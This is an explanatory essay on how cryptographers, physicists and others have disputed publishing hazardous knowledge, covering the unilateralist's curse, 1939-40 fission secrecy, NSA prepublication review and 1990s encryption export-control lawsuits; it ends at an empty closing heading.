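# How research communities settle disputes over dangerous knowledge, from cryptography and virology to frontier AI

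## Why researchers disagree about publishing hazardous results

Scientists normally publish what they find so that others can check it, build on it and give them credit. But some results could also help someone read private messages, break into a hospital's computers or make a disease spread faster, so researchers must decide whether to publish them. Four research communities have argued over that decision, some since the 1970s. Cryptographers, who design and attack the methods that keep messages secret, fear helping spies and criminals read protected traffic, but they trust a cipher only after outsiders have publicly tried to break it. Security researchers, who look for flaws in software, fear that attackers will use a published flaw before anyone fixes it, but publicity also pushes slow companies to fix it. Virologists fear that publishing instructions for making a more contagious virus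 could lead to an accident or an attack, but they want the same knowledge for surveillance and vaccines. Machine-learning researchers, who build AI systems by training them on data, fear that others will use a capable model for fraud or worse, but releasing it openly lets people outside the richest companies study and improve it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) named the common problem in *Information Hazards*, defining an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The danger can lie in specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, or in an idea alone. Once a well-prepared team knows that a fission bomb is possible, for example, it may work out the details without help. Removing the methods section from a paper therefore withholds the data but still reveals the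 idea. Drawing attention to old facts can also add risk, because an attacker has countless methods to choose from and a warning about one of them shortens the search.

Dual-use research is research whose results can be used for both good and harm. That describes a great deal of science, so regulators have looked for a narrower definition. *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework*, a page from ASPR, the US government's health-preparedness office, gives the 2012 federal definition: life-sciences research that one can reasonably expect to yield knowledge or products that someone could directly misapply to pose a significant threat. People can easily disagree about what counts as "reasonably" and "directly". According to the research-training organisation CITI Program, a federal policy of 20 July 2026 replaced several earlier oversight frameworks, so the 2012 definition is now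 historical.

### The range of choices

The least restrictive option is to publish in full. A more cautious group can embargo the finding, keeping it private for an agreed period. Security researchers do this in coordinated disclosure, where they first tell those who can fix a flaw and publish later. Redaction means publishing the result without the hazardous details. Under managed access, a body can release those details to people it has vetted, but somebody has to create and fund that body. Secrecy keeps the whole result inside the group or government that holds it. The most restrictive option is to stop the research, either in one laboratory or across a field through an agreed or imposed moratorium.

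Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, classify release decisions by what is released, when, and to whom. They also point out that AI researchers seldom publish everything. Models, data and source code often go unpublished for practical or commercial reasons, so the usual comparison between "open" and "restricted" science starts from a baseline that was only partly open.

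### Why the choice is hard

Publication cannot be undone, whereas a withheld result can still be published later, which favors waiting in doubtful cases. But waiting can also do harm. While a flaw stays private, people who could protect themselves do not know that they should, and a vaccine developer may lose a year. The gains and losses also fall on different people. Researchers get credit for a paper, while strangers may suffer the attack, and no one involved in the decision represents everyone affected.

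Researchers also disagree about how to weigh rediscovery, the independent finding of the same result by someone else. Secrecy only delays the spread of a result until that happens. Nonlinear, an incubator for projects on long-term risks, discusses this in its guide to the literature on information hazards as "counterfactual rarity", meaning how many others already have the information or soon will. That depends on how much specialised knowledge the result requires, how counterintuitive it is and how strong the incentives to look for it are. If many groups are close, the guide suggests controlling what people do with the knowledge and worrying less about the knowledge itself. One writer summarised in the guide objects that this reasoning assumes a skilled adversary, whereas a typical criminal may never think of something an expert finds obvious but can still learn it from a paper.

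Whittlestone and Ovadya suspect that most disagreement comes from differences in factual beliefs rather than basic values. Researchers disagree about how bad misuse would be and whether restriction would prevent it or only postpone it. They also disagree about whether far more dangerous results are coming soon, which would make it worth practising restraint on harmless ones. Those who distrust restriction point to the risk that a few wealthy laboratories and countries will end up controlling the technology. Much of the disagreement depends on the offence-defence balance, which is whether a published result helps attackers or defenders more, and researchers usually have to decide before anyone has measured it.

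### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) explain in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* why hazardous results will be published too often if any one holder can publish alone, even when everyone involved is careful and public-spirited.

Take a result whose publication would in fact do more harm than good. Several groups hold it, and each estimates the value of publishing with some random error. A group publishes if its estimate comes out positive. Let *p* be the chance that any one group makes this mistake, and *N* the number of groups. The chance that all of them hold back is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *N* times, so the chance that at least one publishes is

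1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If each group independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging the result safe and publishing it, the chance that at least one of five groups publishes is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. With 20 groups it is about 88%. Adding groups raises this chance even if each group is as careful as before, because the most optimistic group can publish without the others' agreement.

The figures hold only if the groups judge independently. If all 20 rely on the same expert or the same mistaken risk assessment, they will tend to be right or wrong together, and if their judgments always match, the chance stays at 10%. Real research communities read the same papers and talk to one another, so the actual chance is presumably somewhere between 10% and the figure for 20 independent groups.

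Bostrom and colleagues suggest several solutions. The groups can pool their evidence, though sharing an information hazard may itself be the disclosure in dispute. Each group can require a wider margin of safety, because its decision matters only when every other group has decided not to publish. In one version of their model, where the true values and the errors both have a standard deviation of 1, a lone group should publish whenever its estimate of the value of publishing is above zero, but the best threshold rises to 0.54 with two possible publishers and to 1 with four. A group can also follow a law, an institution or a majority vote even when it disagrees. The same mathematics applies when any single member can veto publication. The most pessimistic member then decides, and useful results stay hidden.

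Bostrom and colleagues admit that universal deference would probably not have done net good in the past. They cite Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most colleagues with the same access presumably would not have. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a critical post on a rationalist web forum, builds on that admission. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people may mainly remember the mavericks whose actions turned out well, and that earlier societies discouraged independent action so strongly that encouraging it could have helped. The objection still has some force, because the formula assumes that a result is harmful to publish and does not help researchers tell which results are.

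### The fission papers of 1939 and 1940

In January 1939, months before war began in Europe, physicists in the United States learned that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus. If each split released enough new neutrons, a chain reaction might follow, and perhaps a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, had worried about such a reaction since 1933. In *Scientists with a secret* (1976), the historian Spencer Weart used the participants' papers to reconstruct what happened next. Szilard raised the question of secrecy with Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, and Fermi replied "Nuts!" Szilard recalled that both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down a remote possibility, while Szilard thought they should assume a chain reaction would work.

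On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris that a cable asking for restraint in publishing might follow. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot-Curie, describing his own fission work without mentioning secrecy. No cable had arrived by March, when the French group published its finding that fission releases neutrons. The Columbia physicists had found the same thing independently and had already sent their papers to the *Physical Review*. Fermi disliked secrecy but agreed to go along with the majority of his colleagues, and he asked the journal to delay publication.

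Szilard's circle then cabled a plan to Paris. Authors would submit papers to journals as usual, to establish who was first, but the journals would delay printing them. Meanwhile, laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Leading British physicists agreed, as did a rival group in Washington. Niels Bohr also went along, although he doubted the plan could work.

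Joliot-Curie refused to withhold his results because he believed in open science, but Weart found practical reasons too. The French team could not believe that everyone would keep an unprecedented pact that, as far as they knew, two refugees were promoting. They might also lose funding for their work on nuclear power if rivals published first. They expected privately circulated papers to leak to Germany anyway, and an inaccurate American news release had convinced them that the main fact was already public. On 22 April, *Nature* published their estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). In Weart's account, that paper prompted physicists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments, and official research programmes followed.

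The unilateralist's curse only partly explains why the French physicists published. They did think a bomb was many years away, which is the kind of optimistic estimate the model describes. But they were also guessing what their competitors would do, and a group that expects others to publish has little reason to hold back, however dangerous it thinks the result is.

In 1940 physicists began, case by case, to withhold results again. Szilard withheld a paper on reactors, and Fermi, at a senior colleague's request, withheld a measurement of how few neutrons carbon absorbs. Louis Turner at Princeton delayed a paper that, without his realising it, described the easiest route to a bomb. Then in June the *Physical Review* printed a letter from two Berkeley physicists who had carried out the first step of Turner's route without noticing the connection. Protests came from as far away as Britain. Gregory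 Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded journal editors to accept prepublication review, in which authors or editors show a paper to an authority that can object before it appears. Breit sent doubtful papers to a committee of physicists and told the editors what it had decided. Authors could expect their papers to be published later, with the original date. The official US history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* of 1945, dates Breit's proposal to April 1940, while Weart dates it to about the start of June. Both describe a voluntary arrangement that the scientists ran themselves.

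The effect of the secrecy is less certain. Weart thought that publishing Fermi's carbon figure might conceivably have changed the war, because German physicists had wrongly ruled out carbon as a material for reactors. In *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) reject the idea that a mere error misled the Germans. German graphite contained more boron, which absorbs neutrons, than any graphite Fermi's team considered, and the Americans succeeded largely because they found an exceptionally pure raw material in Pennsylvania. In January 1941, Fermi and the German physicist Walther Bothe performed the same test on graphite ash within two weeks of each other and got similarly puzzling results.

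Withholding fission research also hinted at its importance. TIME reported during the war that the *Physical Review* had shrunk from two issues a month to one. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American, British and German journals no longer mentioned fission, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge work on uranium. *Stalin, Fuchs and the Soviet Bombs* (Pais, 1990) relays the view of a participant in the Soviet project that the letter may have played some role in Stalin's decision to start it. Bostrom warns more generally that an adversary who notices an attempt to conceal an idea may infer that it is valuable.

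### When a dispute counts as settled

A dispute over publication is settled in a strong sense when most practitioners follow a rule, breaking it has consequences for the offender, and it has remained in force through a case in which respected researchers had good reason to break it. A dispute that goes quiet because people have tired of it is settled only in a weaker sense.

The 1939 pact failed at the start because the one group outside it could publish without penalty. Breit's system did much better, since editors cooperated and the anger over the Berkeley letter had shown what an offender could expect from colleagues. The discovery of plutonium was a hard case for it. APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024) describes two letters reporting the discovery, work for which two of the authors later shared a Nobel Prize. They submitted the letters in January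 and March 1941, months before the United States entered the war, but the *Physical Review* did not publish them until April 1946. Few other cases tested the rule because, according to the Smyth Report, war work soon absorbed most American physicists and the flow of papers to the committee almost stopped. In 1946 Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which made control over nuclear information a matter of law.

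## Cryptographers and the National Security Agency, 1975 to 1989

In the 1970s American cryptography had no equivalent of the Atomic Energy Act. The government had hardly needed one, because almost everyone in the country who worked on advanced ciphers did so for the National Security Agency (NSA), which deciphers foreign communications and designs the codes that protect American ones. Then banks and businesses began to send sensitive data between computers, and a few university researchers took up the subject.

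In November 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the idea of public-key cryptography. Until then, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a secret key, which someone had to deliver safely. In Diffie and Hellman's scheme each person has a pair of keys and publishes one. Anyone can encrypt a message with the published key, but only the holder of the matching private key can read it, so people who have never met can communicate securely. The holder can also sign a message with the private key, and anyone can check the signature with the published key. Bomgardner's *Non-Secret Encryption*, an article from the NSA's history centre, calls these ideas the foundation of most security protocols in regular use.

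Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) soon turned the idea into a working system, RSA. The mathematician Landau explains it in *Zero Knowledge and the Department of Defense*. A user picks two large prime numbers and publishes their product and an exponent. To encrypt a message, a sender writes it as a number, raises it to the published exponent, divides by the product and keeps the remainder. For example, if the primes are 3 and 11 and the exponent is 3, the product is 33 and the message 4 becomes 31, because 4³ is 64 and 64 divided by 33 leaves 31. Raising 31 to the power 7 and dividing by 33 leaves 4, the original message, but finding that 7 requires knowing the two primes. Multiplying large primes is easy, but nobody knew a fast way to recover them from their product.

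The NSA feared that foreign governments would adopt ciphers it could not break, or discover weaknesses in the ones they already used. According to Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, the agency also worried about its own equipment, some of which dated from shortly after the Second World War. New theory could shorten the working life of machines that were expensive to replace.

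Secrecy had already failed to prevent rediscovery. The NSA's official historian wrote that government cryptologists had found the RSA technique five years earlier and still regarded it as secret. CSL's *Nuclear Weapons, Permissive Action Links, and the History of Public Key Cryptography* recounts that in 1997 the British signals agency GCHQ announced it had helped discover public-key cryptography before the Stanford group did. The NSA had reviewed the grant application behind Rivest's work, but the application was worded so generally that the agency's reviewers missed the threat.

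### The Meyer letter

In July 1977, J. A. Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had published Hellman's papers and was about to hold a symposium at Cornell University. He warned that arms-export rules covered cryptography and that the authors and the IEEE might be prosecuted if they went ahead without government approval. Meyer gave only his home address, but journalists at *Science* discovered that he worked for the NSA.

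One of them suspected that the agency was using Meyer to frighten academics while avoiding blame itself. A Senate committee concluded that he had acted on his own. The NSA's historian agrees, and adds that Meyer had been promoting the same idea inside the agency, where it was one of several under consideration. Admiral Bobby Inman, who became director at almost the same time, spent his first days dealing with the uproar.

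The MIT researchers stopped distributing their paper on lawyers' advice, then resumed. Hellman asked Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz, for an opinion and sent him a memo. Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), who interviewed both Hellman and Inman, describes the memo, in which Hellman accepted that secrecy had helped the Allies in the Second World War. But he argued that computers had since created a commercial need for encryption, and that leaving businesses and citizens unprotected was itself a threat to national security. He had earlier tried to avoid the NSA's sensitive areas, but its staff would not tell him what they were. Their refusal is understandable, since a list of forbidden topics would reveal the agency's weak points, but it meant that a researcher who wanted to cooperate had no way to do so.

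Schwartz thought publication was legal. He promised that Stanford would defend Hellman in court, but warned that it could not pay his fine or go to jail for him. Two graduate students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, had planned to present their own papers. After talking to their families, they let Hellman, a tenured professor, speak for them while they stood beside him on stage. The symposium passed without incident on 10 October. The following May, the Justice Department advised in a non-binding memo that it was unconstitutional to use the export rules to stop private researchers from publishing cryptographic ideas. Courts did not take up that question until the 1990s.

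### Secrecy orders on patents

The government had stronger legal authority when an inventor applied for a patent. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, a defence agency could ask the Patent Office to forbid disclosure. The House Committee on Government Operations' report *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) found that the Patent Office had to comply, that agency heads had delegated the decision to officials far below them, and that no court had ever reviewed whether an order was appropriate. An inventor could seek compensation, but the Defense Department had received only 29 claims since 1945, about one for every thousand orders.

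George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, applied for a patent on an encryption device in October 1977. About six months later he received an order threatening him with two years in prison and a $10,000 fine if he disclosed how it worked. Carl Nicolai and two other engineers in Seattle received a similar order for an inexpensive voice scrambler. NSA staff had disagreed about the scrambler, according to a declassified agency article quoted in a reader comment on Schneier's *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021). Two directorates saw no reason to classify it, and one official noted that the techniques were already public. A third directorate disagreed, and Inman chose to "err on the side of national security".

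Both sets of inventors protested, and newspapers took up their cause. The government lifted the order against Davida in June 1978, calling it a "bureaucratic snafu", and the one against Nicolai in October. The law had not changed, but the NSA had learned that using it against academics and small inventors brought protest and bad press.

### The Public Cryptography Study Group

Inman asked a panel of senior NSA staff what to do. Some wanted to do nothing, because any public argument would alert other countries, especially in the Third World, to the weakness of the devices they had bought. Inman first tried legislation. His lawyers drafted a bill to create a board that could restrict sensitive cryptographic material for up to five years, with prison terms for offenders. But Congress and the Carter administration were moving towards looser controls, and the bill never became law.

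Admiral Inman had more success in person. At Berkeley he spent an hour in what he called "a dialogue of the deaf" with hostile faculty members, until Michael Heyman, the vice chancellor, asked them what they would do if the admiral were telling the truth. The discussion turned to compromises, and the faculty asked for a broker whom both sides trusted. In January 1979 Inman gave the first public speech by any NSA director. He said that some people worried the government had too much power over private cryptography, but "my concern is that the government has too little" (quoted in *Regulating Contested Reality*, Technology's Stories).

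The American Council on Education, an association of universities, agreed to mediate. Its Public Cryptography Study Group began work in 1980 with money from the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main civilian funder of basic research. The group's nine members included university administrators, the NSA's general counsel, and mathematicians and computer scientists nominated by professional societies. Hellman and Davida took part. No member sought security clearance for the work, so the group had to accept the need for secrecy as a working hypothesis. Partly for that reason, it rejected the NSA's proposal for compulsory review.

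In February 1981 the Public Cryptography Study Group recommended a trial of voluntary prepublication review. The NSA would consult the technical societies, name the research areas that concerned it, and invite authors to send it their manuscripts when they submitted them to journals. It would reply promptly and explain its requests "to the extent feasible". An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser. Neither authors nor publishers would have to take part or comply.

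Every member except Davida voted for the plan. Hellman's vote was surprising because he had led the public attack on the Data Encryption Standard, a government cipher he believed the NSA had weakened. He and others had come to accept that the agency had a legitimate interest in their work. Davida wrote in his dissent that reviewers could not reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applied to real systems, and that a voluntary scheme could lead to a compulsory one. He also thought poorly protected businesses were a greater danger to the country than published papers.

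Davida had reason to doubt the agency's assurances. In 1979 Inman called the charge that the NSA had weakened the Data Encryption Standard "totally false". According to the NSA's own history, declassified much later, the agency helped IBM strengthen parts of the design but also pressed the company to shorten the key from 64 bits to 48, and settled for 56. Each bit removed halves the number of keys an attacker must try, so removing eight made an exhaustive search 256 times easier.

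### How the review worked

Wallerstein counted about 46 papers reviewed by 1982. The NSA objected to two and reached an agreement with the authors in both cases. Landau's figures, presumably from earlier that year, are 35 papers and two requests for changes. By the start of 1988 authors had submitted more than 500. The agency no longer gave exact figures, but said it had asked for changes in "a small number", and at least one researcher had withheld a paper at its request. In 1989 an NSA spokeswoman told the *New York Times* that the agency approved about 93% of the papers it received (Markoff 1989, *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections*). If that rate also held for the first 500, the agency objected to roughly 35, though the spokeswoman was counting corporate papers as well as academic ones.

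Some researchers refused to participate. Pierce (1984), in *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, concluded that the scheme had failed and quoted journalist James Bamford's judgement that researchers had "all but officially ignored" it. But Bamford's book came out in 1982, when the scheme had barely started. Wallerstein estimated that the whole field had a few dozen researchers and produced fewer than 100 papers a year. At that rate, 46 submissions in under two years would be at least close to a quarter of the field's output. Participation evidently grew afterwards.

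Taking part in the review changed almost nothing for some authors, because MIT already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other researchers for comment. By the time the agency replied, dozens of people might have read them. NSA officials disliked this simultaneous review, and they worried most that a "blockbuster" paper, one reporting a radical breakthrough, would spread before they could respond. Breit's committee had been better able to stop such a paper in 1940, because journals waited for its decision. Breit could also rely on physicists who shared his fear of Germany, whereas many cryptographers saw the NSA as the danger.

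Federal grants gave the government more leverage. In 1980 the NSA told the NSF that publishing the likely results of research Rivest and Adleman had proposed would harm national security, and offered to discuss funding the work. Adleman feared that NSA money would lead to classification. The NSF funded him instead, but required him to show it any potentially classifiable results and to delay publication for up to 60 days while officials decided whether to classify them. MIT objected to the same clause in Rivest's grant and negotiated different wording.

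### The secrecy order on Shamir and colleagues

Shamir had moved to the Weizmann Institute in Israel, where he, Amos Fiat and Uriel Feige invented a way for people to prove their identity without revealing anything that an eavesdropper could reuse. In a simplified version, a cardholder knows a secret number *s* and publishes its square. (All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large number that nobody can factor.) The cardholder picks a random number *r* and sends its square to a shop. The shop then asks for either *r* or *r* times *s*, and checks the answer by squaring it. An impostor can prepare for either request but not both, and so has a one-in-two chance of passing each round and about a one-in-a-million chance of passing 20. The shop learns nothing that would help it find *s*.

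The three applied for an American patent in July 1986. Their application mentioned "potential military applications", so the Patent Office had to show it to the defence agencies. On 6 January 1987, the Patent Office imposed a secrecy order at the Army's request. The inventors had already spent the previous summer lecturing on the method in Israel, Europe and the United States. They had to warn every American who knew about it of possible imprisonment, and Shamir had to ask a conference committee how to handle a paper that its referees were legally supposed to destroy.

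Scientists at Bell Labs telephoned people they knew, and several computer scientists and a *New York Times* reporter called the NSA. The order was withdrawn within two days, officially because the inventors were not American citizens. The NSA refused to comment, but Shamir publicly thanked "the NSA guys" for their help behind the scenes. Landau suggests that the agency helped because it could follow its competitors' work much more easily if they kept sending it their papers. The NSA therefore risked losing the papers it received through voluntary review if it backed a heavy-handed order. Its cryptologists also knew, unlike the Army's evaluators, that the method was already public.

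### Merkle's paper

In 1989 the NSA apparently did want to suppress a paper. Merkle, one of the students on the stage at Cornell, now worked for Xerox and had designed ciphers that ran fast in software, without special hardware. His paper also discussed the design of S-boxes, the substitution tables inside some ciphers, a subject on which the NSA had restricted publication. Xerox showed the paper to the government while seeking an export licence for a program. Xerox executives said the agency asked them not to publish, but the agency said it had no record of reviewing the paper.

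Xerox did not publish the paper, but Merkle had given copies to several colleagues for comment. One of them, worried that the NSA was restricting the paper, passed it to John Gilmore, a computer consultant in San Francisco. On 13 July Gilmore (1989) posted it on Usenet, a network of discussion groups, and it reached more than 8,000 sites. He argued that the bureaucracy had no legal power to stop anyone who followed the published rules, and cited the export regulations that he believed permitted the posting. Merkle wrote to the sites to say he disagreed with the posting. Markoff reported that Gilmore could not face criminal charges, and Xerox decided not to sue.

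### Why voluntary review faded

By then most researchers had stopped arguing about the review. A panel of the computing society ACM (1994) found that the two-year trial was still running 13 years after the group proposed it and had done no lasting harm to research. Inman later recalled that the trial "fell apart" after about a decade because the uses of cryptography had multiplied so fast. Both accounts could be true if nobody formally ended the trial and it mattered less each year.

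The NSA's restraint explains why there was so little conflict in the meantime. Hundreds of authors voluntarily submitted papers for review, and the agency returned most of them without objection. But the number of objections does not show how many papers the agency would have liked to suppress. If it expected authors to refuse, or feared that they would stop submitting, it had good reason to save its requests for the cases it cared about most. The review also began too late to cover the largest breakthroughs, Diffie and Hellman's scheme and RSA, which were already public.

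A better explanation for why the review could not have held in a serious dispute is that the agency had no power over those who declined. Its bill had died, the Justice Department doubted its reading of the export rules, and publicity had forced it to give up the patent orders of 1978. Merkle's paper comes close to a direct test, because Xerox and Gilmore both had copies. Xerox wanted an export licence and, Gilmore had heard, worried about its business with the NSA. It held the paper back but insisted that pressure had nothing to do with the decision. Gilmore needed nothing from the agency and published the paper without penalty. The NSA could influence people who depended on it for money, licences or contracts, and their share of the field shrank as businesses began to need encryption of their own.

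Corrigan-Gibbs argues that the NSA turned to research funding and technical standards, where it had far more control. Inman came to think he had overestimated the danger. Foreign users adopted strong encryption more slowly than he had expected, so the agency lost less intelligence than it had feared. After thieves stole part of the design of the F-35 fighter jet, he said that if he had to decide again, he would ask how quickly researchers could get good encryption into use.

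## Export controls, from encryption software to model weights

Xerox needed a licence for its program in 1989 because American law treated encryption as a weapon. Export controls require a licence to send goods, software or technical information to foreigners. The Arms Export Control Act let the President draw up a Munitions List of items that needed a licence. The State Department included any software that could keep information secret, alongside tanks, body armour and military radar. Congress had also barred courts from reviewing these designations, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996). Exporters who ignored the list could go to prison, whereas authors could decline the NSA's review.

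The reason for the policy, as the NSA's deputy director William Crowell told the court, was still the agency's fear of losing foreign intelligence.

In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, described the broad definition of "export" in force from late 1996. Describing software to a foreigner inside the United States, or letting them look at it, counted as exporting it. Posting encryption software on a website that foreigners could reach also counted, unless the publisher took adequate precautions to keep them out.

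A company could avoid most of the trouble by weakening its product's encryption. In 1992 the government agreed with the software industry to quickly approve mass-market programs that used either of two specified ciphers with keys of no more than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, so a machine testing a billion keys a second could try them all in about 18 minutes. The same machine would need about 10^22 years to try every 128-bit key.

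To comply with export rules, Netscape, which made the leading web browser, sold a 128-bit edition at home and a 40-bit edition abroad. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a computer scientist in France, broke a message encrypted with the 40-bit edition in eight days, mostly using idle workstations. As a compromise, Lotus gave foreign customers of its Notes program 64-bit keys but attached 24 bits of each key to the message, encrypted so that only the NSA could read them. That left the NSA 40 bits to search and any other attacker 64.

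### PGP and the Clipper chip

In June 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released PGP, a free program that gave anyone with a personal computer strong encryption for e-mail. He had not asked for an export licence, and copies soon appeared abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years. In January 1996 they closed the case without charging anyone or giving a reason, so no court decided whether he had broken the law.

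Meanwhile his supporters had found a way around the rules, which did not apply to printed books. MIT Press published PGP's source code, the human-readable text of the program, as a book in 1995. Two years later volunteers in Europe scanned and proofread thousands of printed pages of a newer version's code to produce a legal international edition.

The Clinton administration offered strong encryption on the condition that the government could get the keys. The Clipper chip, announced in April 1993, encrypted telephone calls with an NSA cipher and an 80-bit key. Each chip also had its own permanent key. Two federal agencies each held half of it, and police with legal authority for a wiretap could obtain both halves. At the start of a call, the chip sent a 128-bit field containing its serial number, the key for that call (encrypted with the chip's permanent key) and a 16-bit checksum. The chip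 at the other end would not decrypt the call until it verified the checksum. Officials promised that products using the system would be easier to export.

*Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994), by Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories, described a flaw in the chip's checksum. The checksum was 16 bits long and had only 65,536 possible values, so a user could feed random fields to a chip until one passed. This took about 42 minutes on average on Blaze's equipment. Other devices would then accept the user's messages, but the police could not recover the key. The delay was too long for phone calls but acceptable for e-mail. The attack did not break the cipher, but it defeated the guarantee of government access, which was the reason for having the chip. Few private customers bought the chip anyway, and foreign buyers in particular had little reason to want a product whose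 keys the American government held.

### Three lawsuits over source code

In February 1994 Phil Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that printed source code for several strong ciphers. The department said the book was outside its jurisdiction. Karn then asked about a disk containing the same code, and the department classified the disk as a munition.

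Judge Charles Richey ruled against Karn in March 1996. He assumed that the code on the disk was speech, but found that the government was regulating it because it helped foreigners encrypt messages, not because of the ideas it expressed. Courts allow such a restriction if it serves an important government interest and limits speech no more than necessary. Karn objected that the code was already available abroad. Richey answered that the President had decided the controls were worthwhile and that judges should not second-guess foreign policy. He also found it rational to treat the disk differently from the book, because Karn conceded that using the printed code took more time and effort.

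An appeals court sent the case back after the rules changed, and in February 1999 a new judge granted an evidentiary hearing (Karn, 1999, *The Applied Cryptography Case*). The government might have had to produce evidence for a policy that Richey had accepted on trust. But the rules changed again in January 2000, and Karn let the court dismiss the case as moot. He wrote in a later version of *The Applied Cryptography Case* (2000) that "for all practical purposes I got everything I wanted".

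Daniel Bernstein was more successful in court. As a graduate student at Berkeley, he wrote Snuffle, a short program that turned a one-way hash function into a cipher. A one-way hash function reduces a message to a fixed-size fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly recover the message from the fingerprint. The export rules covered ciphers but not hash functions, and Bernstein wanted to show that the distinction meant little. The State Department told him he needed a licence to export the program, his instructions in English and even his academic paper. It dropped the requirement for the paper only after he sued in 1995.

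Judge Marilyn Patel ruled for Bernstein three times, and in May 1999 the Ninth Circuit upheld her decision by two votes to one. Judge Betty Fletcher wrote that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, as mathematicians use equations. Requiring a licence before publication was therefore a prior restraint, which American courts almost never allow. The only test for refusing a licence was whether officials thought the export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide, but no deadline applied if they referred the application to the President, and applicants could not challenge a refusal in court. The ruling was narrow. Fletcher left open whether object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, is also speech. She also noted that the government had not argued that publishing Snuffle would directly and immediately endanger national security.

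Judge Thomas Nelson, dissenting, thought the majority had mistaken an unusual use of encryption code for the normal one. An academic may publish code to explain an idea, but most people want it because it encrypts their messages. He would have let Bernstein argue that the rules were unconstitutional as applied to him, but would not have struck them down for everyone.

The victory did not last. The courts had suspended Patel's order during the appeal, so the government never had to obey it. In September 1999 the appeals court agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel and withdrew the May opinion. The government then changed the rules, and the case went back to Patel. Bernstein continued the suit because he thought the new rules were still too burdensome. According to his press release, which McCullagh (2002) circulated in *DOJ says Bernstein encryption case is moot, should be dismissed*,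 the government told the court that it would not enforce several parts of them. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* reports that Patel ruled against him in July 2003 for lack of standing, meaning he had not shown the kind of injury that entitles someone to sue.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. The Commerce Department told him that he could export a printed textbook chapter containing the code but would need a licence to export an electronic copy. He lost in the district court in 1998. The Sixth Circuit reversed that decision in April 2000 in *Junger v. Daley*, holding that the First Amendment protects source code. The judges added that national security can outweigh free speech, but that the government has to show that the harm is real and that the restriction would reduce it.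 They did not decide whether the government had shown this, and sent the case back for the lower court to consider the new export rules.

Because the Ninth Circuit had withdrawn its opinion, *Junger* became the leading case. In a comment that LinuxSecurity reposted in *Impact of Bernstein Cryptography Case Dismissal on Software Rights*, Junger complained that the government avoided First Amendment rulings by promising not to enforce its rules as written. The three lawsuits support that complaint, because none produced a final judgment on how far the government may restrict published encryption code.

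### Why the government retreated

In May 1996 the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, published *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society*. Congress had requested the report, and most of the committee's 16 members received classified briefings. The committee concluded that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm, and that the public could debate the policy properly without access to classified information. It recommended relaxing export controls step by step, beginning with 56-bit products, but not abolishing them. Companies told the committee that they hesitated to criticise the controls in public because they depended on officials for export licences.

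Late that year President Clinton moved control of non-military encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department. Commerce's rules exempted other software if it was publicly available, came from basic research or was already on sale abroad, but encryption got none of these exemptions, so the move relaxed controls less than it seemed to. Commerce let companies export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop systems through which the government could recover keys. The administration dropped that condition in 1998. By then the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, had built a machine for under $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in 56 hours.

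The decisive change took effect on 14 January 2000. After a single technical review, companies could sell retail encryption products with keys of any length anywhere except a few embargoed countries. Anyone could publish source code online after telling the government where to find it.

The lawsuits explain part of the retreat. The White House announced the new policy in September 1999, four months after losing in the Ninth Circuit, and the exemption for public source code covered roughly what the three plaintiffs wanted to publish. But they do not explain why the government also loosened controls on finished commercial products. The Ninth Circuit struck down the rules for those products only because it could not separate them from the rules for source code, so officials could have written a new rule covering only object code.

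Industry pressure better explains the release of commercial products. It had already won concessions in 1996 and 1998, before any appeals court had ruled, and by 1999 more than half of the House of Representatives had sponsored a bill to remove most of the controls. The companies' best argument was foreign competition. In June 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries, at least 167 of which used strong ciphers. Strong ciphers had been available abroad for years without changing the policy, and Richey had treated that availability as irrelevant. Foreign supply carried political weight once American companies could show Congress that they were losing sales.

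The exemption for printed code probably mattered least. It had existed throughout the dispute and made the rules look ridiculous, but foreign businesses such as banks were not going to get their security software by typing it in from a book.

### The benefits and the later costs

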